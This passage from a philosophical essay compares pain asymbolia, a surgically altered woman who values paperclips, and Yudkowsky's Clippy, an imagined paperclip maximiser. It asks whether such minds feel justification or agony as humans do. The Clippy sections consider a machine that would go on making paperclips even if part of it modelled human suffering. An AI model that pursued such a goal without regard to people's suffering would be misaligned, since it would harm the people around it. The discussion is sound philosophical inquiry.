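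The evidence from brain damage is also thin. All six patients had strokes that affected the insula, but the damage often spread to neighbouring areas. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* reports that no study has replicated the finding of asymbolia after damage to the insula. It describes a patient who was still emotionally aware of pain after losing much of the insula, the amygdala and another region involved in emotion, on both sides of the brain.

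Asymbolia is therefore some evidence that a feeling can keep part of its quality when it stops repelling the person who has it. It doesn't support Otto, because the patients become indifferent to pain and aren't drawn to it.

In a moral version of asymbolia, the woman who wants paperclips tells a lie after her operation and notices the old tightness and the old sense that something is wrong. She recognises the feeling, but it no longer seems to have anything to do with her, much as the depersonalised patient's anger seemed to him. If Grahek is right about asymbolia, the feeling has lost a part. If Klein is right, the feeling could be intact, and she has changed in a way that stops her from caring about it.

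### A mind built only for paperclips

All of these people started with human brains, but Yudkowsky's essay also discusses Clippy, an imaginary machine designed from the beginning to make as many paperclips as possible. Clippy doesn't consider whether an act is justified, only whether it leads to more paperclips. Yudkowsky invents the word "clippyflurph" for what Clippy works out instead of a justification. When he compared sight with sound, he meant that the feeling of clippyflurph would differ from our feeling of justification by more than red differs from blue.

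A red flash and a blue flash are both coloured, while a red flash and a trumpet note have little in common except that both can be sudden or intense. So Yudkowsky is claiming that Clippy's feeling would belong to a different general kind from ours, which is a stronger claim than that it would have a new object or an unfamiliar overtone. His reason is that what Clippy works out has a different structure from anything our sense of justification responds to.

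This is easier to believe of Clippy than of the woman, because Clippy would share none of the brain systems that make things attractive or repellent to us. But a different structure doesn't guarantee a wholly different feeling. If Clippy felt drawn towards paperclips in any sense, its experience would have a positive valence and would share at least that with ours. We know too little about how feelings depend on the systems that produce them to say whether Clippy would feel drawn towards anything.

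Clippy might also feel nothing. It could work by predicting how many paperclips each action would produce and taking the action with the highest number. A chess program picks its moves in roughly this way, and few people think it has feelings. Yudkowsky allows for this, since he describes only what Clippy's feeling would be like *if* its designers had built it to have experiences. If they hadn't, there would be no feeling to compare with ours. The woman would presumably still be conscious after her operation, so we can learn little about her from a machine that feels nothing.

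Yudkowsky quotes an unnamed early transhumanist who took a very different view of such a mind: "Only a zombie wouldn't value Heaven over Hell." A zombie here is a being without any experience. On this view, the badness of agony is part of what agony is like, for reasons nobody yet understands, so a mind that felt agony could not regard it as neutral, whatever its designers had told it to produce.

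The view is plausible for agony itself, since people don't have to learn that agony is bad by noticing what it leads to. Asymbolia isn't a counterexample, because someone who doesn't mind her pain isn't in agony. If the view is right, Otto could not exist.

It is less clear that the badness of agony would control what Clippy did. Clippy might model human beings in such detail that some part of it suffered as they do. That suffering would be bad, but if the suffering part had no connection to the part that chooses actions, Clippy would go on making paperclips. The view that understanding agony would be enough to win Clippy over also has a consequence that is hard to accept. If a machine experienced paperclips as supremely wonderful, then by the same reasoning we would have to start making them once we understood its experience. A defender of this view could reply that agony is bad in itself,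 whereas the machine's experience only presents something else as good.

Felt rightness can be mistaken, as the machine's experience can, because an act can feel right without being right. If the surgeon made the woman feel agony whenever someone melted down a box of paperclips, her agony would be as bad as anyone else's. That would give us a good reason not to melt the paperclips, but no reason to agree with her about them.
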